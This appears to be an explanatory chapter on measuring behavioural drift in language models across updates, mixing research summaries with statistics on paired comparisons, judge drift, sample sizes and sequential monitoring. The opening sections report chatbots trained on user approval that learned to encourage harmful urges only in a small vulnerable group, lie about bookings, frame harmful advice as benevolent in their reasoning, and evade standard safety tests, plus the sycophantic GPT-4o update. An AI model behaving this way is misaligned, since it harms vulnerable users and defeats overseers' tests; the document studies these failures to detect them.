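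GPT-4o-mini read the conversations to score harm, but the simulation itself recorded whether users in action-advice went ahead with the action. The chatbot began as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. It behaved well at first in nearly every setting, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Harmful behaviour also appeared in models from Google's Gemma 2 family, the largest of which has 27 billion weights.

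At first, harmful behavior could win approval from every simulated user. Since that is unrealistic for therapy, Williams and colleagues then divided the therapy users into vulnerable and non-vulnerable groups. The chatbot could read notes that described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Only the vulnerable users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful urges. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage those urges while giving everyone else suitable advice.

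In a variant where the notes said that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to tell the groups apart by colour, and did so faster than with notes that mentioned gullibility. When there were no notes and both groups opened with identical messages, it had to tell them apart during the conversation and made more mistakes. In that setting, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the rest.

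### Why the tests and the remedies failed

Williams and colleagues ran the trained chatbots through published tests of sycophancy and toxicity. In one test, the user asks a quiz question and suggests an answer. In another, the user asks for feedback on a poem, argument or piece of maths that they claim to like or to have written. In a third, the model completes sentences that could turn toxic. Scores often barely changed, even for chatbots trained entirely on vulnerable users. The chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users matched the original model's scores.

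None of those test prompts contained the cue that set off the harmful behaviour, so a larger test of the same kind would have missed it too. The chatbot had drifted a long way, but only on a small set of inputs that the tests did not cover. Williams and colleagues conclude that a search for such behaviour has to use inputs like those in training, which usually only the developer has. Reading the chatbot's written reasoning was not a dependable safeguard either, because the reasoning nearly always described harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

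Mixing standard safety examples into every round of training to prevent the problem did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data. It did improve the test scores, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the chatbot was safer when it was almost as harmful as one trained without the examples.

They also had GPT-4o-mini filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions of the filter, including one with a written set of principles, one with a five-point harm scale and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In booking-assistance, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to discourage people from booking. The filter missed much of this gentler steering, although its instructions specifically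 mentioned hidden errors. In therapy-talk and political-questions, it caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behavior from the borderline ones that got through. Removing every clearly bad example may not be enough if slightly worse answers consistently get better ratings among the examples that remain.

### How much the simulated users matter

One objection is that no real people took part. A language model guessed how users would feel, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble. The booking tool always failed. In action-advice, users who took the harmful action always had a good experience, an outcome Williams and colleagues themselves call unrealistic.

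They reply that the result doesn't depend on typical users being like this. If a chatbot can single out 2% of users, only a few people need to reward bad advice, and it would be surprising if nobody did. They add that repeated training on real vulnerable people would be expensive and ethically doubtful. They also cite work from around the same time by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions.

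This result is a good answer to the objection that most people wouldn't rate answers that way. It is weaker evidence of how easily a chatbot could find the few vulnerable users, because the notes in the 2% experiment practically labelled them. The variants with fainter cues used an even split between vulnerable and other users. When the researchers made the cues hard to read, the chatbot struggled to tell the groups apart from a single message but managed with two. The researchers did not test users who are both rare and hard to recognise, which is probably closer to real life. A stronger model might recognise such users more easily, but the experiments can't show this.

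The loop also rewarded only user approval, whereas companies usually reward accuracy and safety too. The experiments show that this kind of drift can happen and that common tests can miss it, but not how often it happens in products.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trained its April 2025 update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on a mix of user approval and other rewards. It began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

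According to OpenAI's later account, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed the use of memory, and included fresher training data. OpenAI tested these changes one by one before combining them. It decided to launch after good results in offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, and in a small A/B test, a live comparison with the existing model. Some expert testers were uneasy, mostly about tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy and researchers were already studying related problems, but the release tests included none of that work. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision.

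Its explanation of the cause is much more tentative. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that changes which had each looked beneficial may together have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI believed the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had given a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

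OpenAI did not claim to have proved that thumbs-up data made ChatGPT sycophantic. The explanation is plausible because it fits the experiments on approval well, but several things changed at once. OpenAI could have isolated the effect by training the same update without the new thumbs-up reward and giving both versions a sycophancy test. Its account mentions no such comparison and gives no figure for how much sycophancy rose.

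OpenAI restored the previous model and promised to change its release process. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, announce even subtle updates and their known limitations, and give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback.

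### What live feedback can correct

The same episode also supports using live feedback. The offline tests and the small trial missed the problem, but monitoring that included user feedback made it clear within two days of the full release. OpenAI also said it hadn't fully recognised how many people were turning to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. A simulation based on the earlier usage would have included too few of those conversations.

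Real users bring up cases that nobody thought to simulate. If a popular code library renames a function, real programmers will start rejecting the old name right away, but a simulated programmer trained on last year's code will keep accepting it. Fresh ratings also give the reward model examples of the current version's output, which is why Gao and colleagues recommend collecting them and why over-optimisation shrank in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues.

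Some people object to flattery without researchers asking them about it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT, and in about 1.3% of them users reported that sycophancy had damaged their trust in it. One user called it annoying and no longer trusted its evaluations. Such a small minority would hardly affect an average rating, but someone reading their comments could learn a lot.

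Live feedback works best on mistakes that people notice before they rate a response. A programmer sees at once that a suggestion won't compile. But a traveller may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that has invented a booking, and only discover at the airport that the booking doesn't exist, after the rating has already gone into training.

The effect of feedback also depends on how the developer uses it. In April 2025, OpenAI used feedback both to train the model, which probably contributed to the problem, and to monitor the result, which helped reveal it. Training on a rating tends to raise it even if the model hasn't improved, so it makes sense to keep some feedback out of training and use it only as a check. Pilcrow's maker could train on Tab presses and separately measure how much of the accepted code programmers deleted within a week. If acceptances and deletions rose together, the maker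 would have reason to suspect that Pilcrow was getting better at winning acceptance but not at writing code.

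## Comparing a model's answers before and after an update

To find out whether an update changed Pilcrow, its maker can keep the March release, give it and the June version the same 1,000 half-finished files, and compare their answers file by file. Statisticians call this a paired comparison. If each version had its own random set of files, one set might be harder, and the gap in scores would partly reflect that difference. Pairing avoids this and also shows which answers changed.

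A paired comparison requires the earlier version, but outsiders often have to trust the version label. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found that none of the nine model developers they examined published enough information for anyone else to verify which model was answering.

### Changes that an average hides

The disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which two versions give different outcomes, reveals changes that cancel out in an average. Here are some invented results for Pilcrow:

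| March version | June version | Files | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 740 | None |
| Correct | Wrong | 60 | −6 points |
| Wrong | Correct | 60 | +6 points |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | 90 | None |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | 50 | None |

Each version gets 800 files right, so accuracy stays at 80%. But the outcomes differ on 60 + 60 + 50 = 170 files, a disagreement rate of 17%.

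Researchers call the 60 newly broken files negative flips, but they calculate the negative flip rate in different ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an early paper on the subject, divides by all inputs, which gives 6% here. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the inputs that the older version got right, which gives 7.5%.

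Sheng and Lu studied five updates within families of open models. Each update raised average accuracy by between 4 and 20 points. On a set of 500 short programming problems, the older models solved between 121 and 296, and their successors failed 17 to 40 of those. Sheng and Lu also looked for a warning sign, such as low confidence, that would identify the broken answers, but found none that worked for every task and update. According to *MUSCLE* (2024), negative flips are more common when the new model is only slightly better than the old one, so a small change in average accuracy doesn't mean that few answers changed.

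### Subtracting ordinary variation

Two runs of one unchanged version also disagree sometimes. A null test, which compares such runs, shows how much disagreement to expect without any update. Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, ask each question twice in each state of the system and calculate:

excess disagreement = disagreement between versions − average disagreement within a version

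Ning and Li tried this on a system that searches a collection of web pages before answering. The model stayed the same, but the searchable part of the collection grew from one section to seven. Over 400 questions, answers from before and after the change differed in meaning 21.1% of the time. Repeated answers with the collection unchanged differed 10.9% of the time, about 10 points less. A tester who asked each question only once before and after the change would have attributed about twice as much change to the larger collection. Accuracy fell by just 1.5 points.

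On 40 of the questions, the system gave one answer both times before the change and another both times after it. For example, it identified a ship as *The Devastator* both times with the small collection and as *The Executor* both times with the large one.

The excess is insensitive to small shifts, and it is not the share of questions whose answers changed. If a model picks between two answers with equal probability and an update makes the split 60 to 40, the excess disagreement on that question is only one percentage point. An update that slightly shifted Pilcrow's preferences on every file would barely raise the excess.

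Asking each question more times helps show which ones a model now answers better or worse. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two small open models, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, each of 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. Cacioli classed 15.3% of the questions as reliably improved and 12.7% as reliably worse.

That threshold was low, since a shift of two correct answers in ten was enough to meet it. On a question that a model gets right half the time, chance alone would produce a shift at least that large about half the time. However, about 24% of the questions shifted by at least four answers in ten, which chance would produce only about one time in nine on such a question, so most of the reported change looks real.

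For another pair, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, Cacioli checked how well a single run of each version would have detected changed answers. The single-run comparison flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them had not reliably changed by the ten-run standard. It also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed.

### Testing whole distributions of answers

A model's possible answers to a prompt, with their probabilities, form a distribution. Three kinds of test check whether the distributions before and after an update differ by more than chance. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) compares scores given to the answers, such as how toxic each one is. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the text itself. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) compares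 the probabilities the model gives to possible first tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Test | What the tester needs | Size of one test | Reported detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral Shift Auditing | Answers from both versions and a program to score them | Up to 2,000 prompts | Almost 80% for the least altered models | Under 5% |
| Model Equality Testing | Answers from both versions | 250 answers from each | Median of 77.4% | Limit set at 5% |
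| Token-probability tracking | Probabilities returned with the answers | 10 one-token answers from each | AUC of 0.915 | Depend on the alarm threshold |

AUC is the probability that a changed model gets a higher test result than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each team tested different changes, so the rows are not a ranking. Model Equality Testing had an AUC of only 0.670 when Chauvin and colleagues ran it on their own set of changes, many of them tiny.

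**Behavioral Shift Auditing** works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The tester starts with a stake of 1. For each prompt, a program scores both versions' answers from 0 to 1. A small neural network, trained on the results so far, converts each score into a number, φ, chosen to bring out any difference between the versions. The stake then changes as follows:

new stake = old stake × (1 + φ(old version's score) − φ(new version's score))

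If the two versions have the same distribution of scores, the φ terms cancel on average and the stake does not tend to grow. A tester who raises the alarm when the stake reaches 20 then has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even when checking after every batch of prompts. If the stake grows by 1% per prompt, it reaches 20 after about 300 prompts. To tolerate small changes, the tester divides the stake by a fixed amount at each step, so only larger differences make it grow.

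Richter and colleagues tested this on three small models whose safety training they had partly or wholly undone. They ran the false-alarm check 24 times per model, so a rate under 5% means at most one false alarm for each. The mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence than that experiment. They also fine-tuned a model on several groups of ordinary tasks. One group, which included describing code and detecting stereotypes, made the model more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

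A positive result shows that the scores have shifted, but not which prompts or training data caused the shift. A negative result can also mislead, because the test compares the overall distribution of scores. The 60 files that Pilcrow's update fixed would cancel out the 60 it broke. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test can miss isolated changes, such as bad behaviour that appears only after a hidden trigger. The chatbots that learned to give harmful advice to 2% of users would probably pass.

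**Model Equality Testing** needs no scoring program. It measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same character or token. The test statistic is:

distance = average similarity within the old answers + average similarity within the new answers − 2 × average similarity between old and new

This distance is twice Ning and Li's excess disagreement, but with a different measure of similarity. To see whether the distance could be due to chance, the tester randomly splits all the answers into two groups, recalculates the distance, and repeats this many times. If few of the distances from these random splits are as large as the real one, the versions probably differ.

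In summer 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin used the test on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The result could depend on the prompts. One company's Llama 3.1 8B passed when it continued Wikipedia articles but failed on coding and general instructions.

The distance doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse. On the coding task, differences in distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps. The distance also doesn't show why the answers changed. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found large distances between copies of the same model running on different serving software, which a tester could mistake for a change of model. In the paper's simulations, the test also detected fewer than 20% of cases in which a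 provider replaced a small model with a lower-precision copy.

*DiFR* (2025) describes another option for a tester who can run the reference version privately. The tester collects one answer per prompt from the live service and typically 100 from the reference version, then checks how the live answer's words rank in the reference version's probabilities. If nothing has changed, every rank should be equally common across many prompts.

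**Token-probability tracking** is the cheapest of the three. The tester sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token, along with the log-probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) of the most likely first tokens. Log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the tester repeats the request ten times for each version and averages the results for each token. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the two versions' averages. The tester again shuffles the results between versions to check whether this difference is larger than chance would explain.

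An irrelevant prompt can reveal an update because retraining usually changes nearly all of a model's weights at least slightly. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking GPT-4.1 every hour would have cost about 14 cents a year. But only 23% of the working services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, returned the probabilities the method needs.

Chauvin and colleagues followed 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked four providers about some of the earlier changes, but two didn't reply and two declined to give details, so none of the 37 has been confirmed. The test can't distinguish new weights from new chips or software, and it can miss changes that only affect later parts of an answer.

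A follow-up by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, presents a method that needs only the text of the reply. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely start of the reply. Even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so that one of the tokens stops appearing. Five such prompts, sent three times each, gave an AUC of 0.9. Over 23 days the team found lasting changes in eight of 53 services. One provider confirmed in its public changelog that it had started sending requests for one model to an entirely different one.

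Pilcrow's weights change every two hours, so a test this sensitive could flag every update without showing whether anything important had changed. It would be more useful for checking models that are supposed to stay fixed, such as the March reference version or the model that grades the answers.

### When the judge changes

Counting different outcomes often requires a judge model, a language model that scores another model's answers. If one judge scored Pilcrow's answers in March and its successor scored them in June, the difference in scores would reflect changes in both Pilcrow and the judge. The judge's supplier may replace it without announcing the change.

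*MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses an AI model as a judge to monitor product recommendations at the retailer Target. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used the same ten-point scale differently. After the team rewrote the scoring prompt to suit o3, GPT-5's AUC for identifying bad recommendations fell from 0.836 to 0.528, barely better than guessing.

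One solution is for Pilcrow's maker to freeze the judge by downloading an open model and using that exact copy to score both the saved March answers and the June ones. The company then has to run the judge itself, and the judge gets out of date. For example, it may mark correct code as wrong because the code uses a library released after the judge was trained. Any weakness in its grading also remains, and Pilcrow could learn to exploit it if the company uses the same judge in training.

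A company that can't freeze the judge can check it with anchor items. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the current judge rescore a fixed set of human-graded answers at regular intervals. Because the answers and their human grades never change, a lasting shift in the judge's scores for them must come from the judge.

Suppose the anchors' average score rises from 7.0 to 7.6 while Pilcrow's rises from 7.2 to 7.7. Pilcrow appears to have improved by 0.5, but the judge now scores the same anchor answers 0.6 higher. If the change in the judge inflates all scores equally, Pilcrow has become 0.1 worse.

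*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) finds that a new judge can score one criterion more harshly and another more leniently than the old one, and can rank the same answers in a different order. It recommends subtracting a constant only when the whole scale has moved. If the rankings have changed, the company should have the new judge rescore the old answers too. If the new judge can't distinguish good answers from bad ones, its scores shouldn't be used.

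Rescoring one anchor for every twenty ordinary answers adds only 5% to the number of judge calls. Paying people to grade the anchors carefully at the start costs more. Anchors also become outdated. If Pilcrow starts writing in a new style and the new judge scores that style too low, anchors written in the old style won't reveal the problem.

### When the questions leak or go out of date

If Pilcrow's maker runs its tests through the same editor that programmers use, the test files can end up in the feedback log and then in the training data. Later versions may then do better on those files without improving at anything else. The same can happen more slowly if engineers keep adjusting the training until the model passes the test questions it had failed.

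To check for this, the company can write new files of the same kind and test both the March and June versions on them. It doesn't matter if the new files are harder, because both versions are tested on the same ones. If the June version scores six points higher than the March version on the old files but only one point higher on the new ones, most of the apparent improvement is probably specific to the old files.

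Somebody has to write the new questions and check the answers, and each set stops being fresh once it leaks. The company also has to keep the March version working. Fresh questions don't solve the problem of models recognising when they are being tested, which is discussed later.

Even if a question set stays secret, it can stop resembling real use. Seegmiller and Preum found that chatbot prompts changed noticeably in about a year, and programmers' habits change too. If many of Pilcrow's users have moved to a new database library since March, a test with no examples of that library can show no drift while suggestions for those users get worse.

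The remedy is to sample recent requests and give them to both versions. Nesen and colleagues' system samples products roughly in proportion to their traffic but always includes some that are rarely viewed. Pilcrow's maker could do the same with programming languages, so that a few popular ones don't crowd out the rest. It would need permission to use customers' code, and somebody would have to grade the answers to requests that don't come with a correct one.

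Changing the sample every month also makes the monthly results harder to compare, so the company should keep a fixed set of questions too. If safe database queries fell by two points on the fixed set and five on June's requests, both figures could be right, because the fixed set covers the work the company tested at launch and June's requests cover the work programmers are doing now.

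## How large a sample a drift claim needs

Suppose Pilcrow's maker reports that the share of safe database queries fell by two percentage points between March and June. Chance could easily explain a fall of that size in a small test but not in a very large one. A test's size could mean the number of files (say, 1,000), answers per file (ten), training runs (two) or programmers giving ratings (50). Which of these needs to be large depends on the claim, and a high count of one doesn't make up for a low count of another.

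| Claim | What to count |
|---|---|
| The June version does worse than the March version on files like these | Files |
| The June version does worse on exactly these files | Answers to each file |
| This way of training prevents drift | Separate training runs |
| People who grade code would mark the June version lower | Graders |
| Programmers find the June version less useful | Programmers |
| Pilcrow gets worse at most updates | Updates |

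### One training run is one result

Training a model twice on the same data with the same settings usually produces two different models, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed determines these choices. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on harmless instructions, using five seeds for each set-up, and then sent them 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, two copies that differed only in their seed complied with 73% and 82% of the requests. A company that compared only those two copies might have blamed the nine-point gap on its latest data. Every set-up made the models more harmful than the originals, so that finding didn't depend on the choice of seed.

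In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) taught models to reason in Greek. They spent weeks interpreting small differences between training recipes and built five more sets of training data to fix a problem they thought they saw. Then they trained one model three times, changing only the random seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question test. The gap between the best and worst runs was 7.7 points, while the usual error bar for a test of that size was ±3.4 points.

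More questions would not have helped, for a reason Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. When a model answers 1,000 questions, the random variation in each answer is independent of the others, so most of it cancels out. A training seed affects the weights behind every answer, so it can push many answers in the same direction. In one of the Greek models, a new seed cut the share of true statements that the model recognised as true from 84.7% to 17.3%. Testing that model on a thousand more statements would have measured it very precisely without showing what the next training run would produce.

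A single run can be seriously misleading about whether a method prevents drift. *InstructReplay* (2026) presents a method for preserving a model's general behaviour while it learns new facts. In one setting, three runs of the method changed the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by −4.56, −4.56 and −0.35 points. The third run alone would suggest that the method almost completely protected the model's knowledge. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same reward each produced a statistically significant effect, meaning one larger than chance would usually produce, but the effect was positive in two runs and negative in the other.

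Some training set-ups vary less between runs. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports three nearly identical reinforcement learning runs whose results agreed within their error bars, although two of the three models were tested only once. A developer has to measure the spread between its own runs, because other people's results are a poor guide to it.

This matters when the company says what caused the change between its March and June versions or promises that its method will prevent the next one. It doesn't matter if the company claims only that the June version is worse, since both models already exist.

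### The error in a rate and in a difference

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions the tester could have asked. Another sample would give a slightly different score, and the standard error measures how much scores typically vary between samples. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right,

standard error of a rate = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

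A score of 90% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from about 88.1% to 91.9%.

If the two versions answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two rates. A paired comparison usually has a smaller error. Write b for the share of answers that the update broke and c for the share that it fixed:

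standard error of a paired difference = √((b + c − (b − c)²) ÷ n)

In the earlier example, Pilcrow's update broke 60 files out of 1,000 and fixed another 60, so the standard error of the paired difference is √(0.12 ÷ 1,000), or 1.1 points. With a separate set of 1,000 files for each version, it would have been 1.8 points.

These intervals assume that the average of many results follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation in small tests. In *Position*, a paper on error bars for small tests, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. For a single rate, they recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which common statistical software can calculate.

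### When a thousand answers count as fewer

Asking the same question again gives less information than asking a new one. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the test's questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half, but more repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds. By the same formula, 2,000 answers collected by asking 200 questions ten times each are only as informative as single answers to 500 questions.

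Repeats are more useful for comparing two similar versions. Pairing removes much of the variation between questions, so random variation in the answers makes up more of the remaining noise. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With separate sets of problems, two models scoring near 50% would have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing reduces this to about 8 points, and averaging many answers to each problem reduces it further, to between 2 and 4.

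Tests of agents on long tasks also need many repeats. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that, for coding agents on a set of 500 tasks, detecting a two-point gain took about nine runs through the whole set and detecting a one-point gain took about 36. Miller advises against saving money by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, because the test would then measure the model at a setting its users may not have.

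Paraphrases cause a similar problem. Kaplan's test of a model's dispositions has 30 questions on self-interest, each in six wordings, for 180 prompts in total. If a model accepts extra computing power in one wording, it will probably accept it in the others, so Kaplan counts 30 questions and not 180 prompts. Statisticians call such a group of related items a cluster. Miller's correction for clusters is equivalent to this formula:

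clustered standard error = √(sum over clusters of (total deviation in the cluster)²) ÷ n

An answer's deviation is its score minus the average score, and n is still the total number of answers. The formula adds up the deviations in each cluster before squaring, so unrelated deviations mostly cancel, while deviations that rise and fall together increase the standard error. If all six answers to each question are identical, the formula gives exactly the error of a 30-question test. If the correlation between wordings is 0.5, the 180 prompts are equivalent to about 51 independent ones.

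The size of the correction varies a lot between tests. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered error was three times the ordinary one, so the test was about as precise as 1,000 unrelated questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered error was just 10% larger than the ordinary one. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the corrected intervals were still too narrow when there were few clusters.

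People's ratings form clusters too. If 50 programmers rate 40 suggestions each, the company has 2,000 ratings but only 50 people, and a few who dislike short suggestions can move the average. (The same issue arises with votes in RSI Arena, a feedback-loop experiment described later.)

When a model judges the answers, adding more questions doesn't remove differences between judges, so a larger test with one judge can produce a very narrow interval around the wrong number. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models score 141 answers for safety. About 60% of the uncertainty in the average score came from general differences between the judges and their disagreements about particular answers. In Messing's safety and political examples, ordinary standard errors were 53–70% smaller than they should have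 been.

The problem is less severe for drift, because a judge that is generally too lenient will be too lenient with both versions. But if Pilcrow's update made its answers shorter and the judge scores short answers higher, this bias will look like an improvement. Scoring a sample of the answers with two or three different judges would help reveal it.

### The smallest change a test can find

Before running a test, the company should work out its minimum detectable drift, the smallest change that the test would probably find. By convention, testers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real change:

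minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error of the difference

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. A result has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant at the 5% level. If the true drift were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of the results would fall short of that threshold by chance. For 80% of results to reach it, the true drift has to be 0.84 standard errors larger. For Pilcrow's 1,000 paired files, with a standard error of 1.1 points, the minimum detectable drift is about 3.1 points. The reported two-point fall is smaller than this test could reliably detect.

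The same formula gives the sample size needed to detect a particular change. With separate questions for each version,

questions per version = 2.8² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 680 independent answers from each version. Halving the drift roughly quadruples the sample needed, so detecting a fall from 90% to 87.5% takes about 2,500 answers from each version.

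Pairing can greatly reduce the number of files the test needs, depending on how many answers change. If the update breaks 8% of answers and fixes 3%, the company needs about 340 files to detect the five-point fall. If it breaks 5% and fixes none, about 150 are enough. The company won't know these shares in advance, but it can estimate them from earlier updates.

A claim about a training method needs the same calculation, with training runs in place of questions. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book on reinforcement learning for language models, uses a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. Comparing two methods then takes about 16 runs of each to detect a five-point difference, 44 for three points and about 100 for two. Verma warns that the standard deviation has to come from separate runs. Variation between checkpoints within one run is a different quantity, so Pilcrow's 84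 checkpoints a week don't count as 84 runs.

Few developers can afford that many runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 runs per recipe to confirm their largest effect and 40 for a smaller one, and they couldn't pay for either. Even those figures are rough, because they estimated the standard deviation from only three runs. Their estimate was 4.4 points, but if the scores follow a bell curve, the true value could be from about 2 to 28. Reducing the variation between runs can be cheaper than adding more runs. One of Verma's set-ups had about a third of the standard deviation of another, which cut the number of runs needed from 56 to about seven.

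A test that finds no significant drift may simply have been too small. The equivalence bound measures how large a change could still be present. Kaplan calculates it as the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% confidence interval for the drift. The interval is 90% because the method checks for a rise and a fall separately, each at the 5% level. In Pilcrow's test on 1,000 files, the measured drift was zero and the interval extended 1.645 standard errors each way, so the bound was 1.8 points. If the company had tested 100 files, with six broken and six fixed, the measured drift would again have been zero, but the bound would have been 5.7 points.

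Neither test detected drift, but only the larger one could support a promise to keep drift under two points. The company should choose the limit before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to call whatever bound it gets acceptable. Precision also depends on the model. With the same 30 questions on self-interest, Kaplan's minimum detectable drift ranged from about 3 to 11 points across models.

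### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose Pilcrow writes 300 database queries in a test and none is dangerous. The formula for the standard error of a rate gives zero, as if the company had proved that Pilcrow never writes a dangerous query. Bowyer and colleagues use this kind of result to show how the usual error bars fail.

A better approach is to find the highest true failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials. Solving (1 − rate)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives about 1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of trials. If Pilcrow writes 100,000 queries a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 1,000 dangerous queries a day. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

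Drift in a rare failure is even harder to detect. If an update raised the rate of dangerous queries fivefold, from 0.1% to 0.5%, the new version would still have a 22% chance of producing none in 300 trials. A practical alternative is to choose files where dangerous queries are more likely, such as ones that handle passwords. This produces more failures to compare, but it no longer gives a direct estimate of the overall rate.

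A sample can also miss rare groups of users. In the simulated training by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot learned to harm a vulnerable 2% of its users. A random sample of 100 users would include nobody from a group that size about 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰), and at most one member 40% of the time. Collecting 100 conversations from each user wouldn't change either figure.

Measuring drift within the group also takes a much larger sample than finding one of its members. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% among those users, with one answer from each, would take about 680 of them per version. Since they make up 2% of all users, a random sample would need about 34,000 people per version to include that many. The company could instead recruit the 680 directly from the group, provided it knows that the group exists and can recognise its members.

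### Testing every checkpoint

A 5% risk of a false alarm is tolerable for one test but not for a test at every update. Composer's fastest reported rate, one checkpoint every five hours, would produce about 1,750 checkpoints a year. If a company tested each one at the 5% level and the model never drifted, it would still get roughly 90 false alarms a year. If it instead ran 20 independent tests on each checkpoint to cover more behaviours, about 64% of unchanged checkpoints would fail at least one.

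*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can correct for this with Holm's method, which sorts the tests by p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if nothing had changed. With 20 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 ÷ 20, the next below 0.05 ÷ 19, and so on until a p-value misses its threshold. The library includes every comparison in the correction, so a user can't make a result look stronger by leaving out the tests that found nothing. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired comparison to a single test of several versions, which the company can use if it wants to know only whether any of them differ.

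Stricter thresholds make real drift harder to detect. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year at about 5%, the company would have to count a result as drift only if it was at least about 4.2 standard errors from zero in any of 1,750 tests. The minimum detectable drift would rise from 2.8 to about 5 standard errors, so the company would need roughly three times as many questions to detect the same change. It would also still be judging each checkpoint alone, even though ten slightly poor results in a row are much stronger evidence of drift than one.

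CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, combines the results. Statisticians developed it in the 1950s for quality control in factories. It keeps a running total, which starts at zero and changes after each checkpoint:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + shortfall − allowance)

The shortfall is how far the checkpoint scored below the reference version, measured in standard errors, and it is negative if the checkpoint scored higher. The allowance stops small random dips from building up. A common choice is an allowance of 0.5 and an alarm when the total reaches 5. If every checkpoint scored exactly one standard error below the reference, the total would grow by 0.5 each time and set off the alarm at the tenth checkpoint. No single result would have looked unusual. (A second total, with the signs reversed, can watch for rises.)

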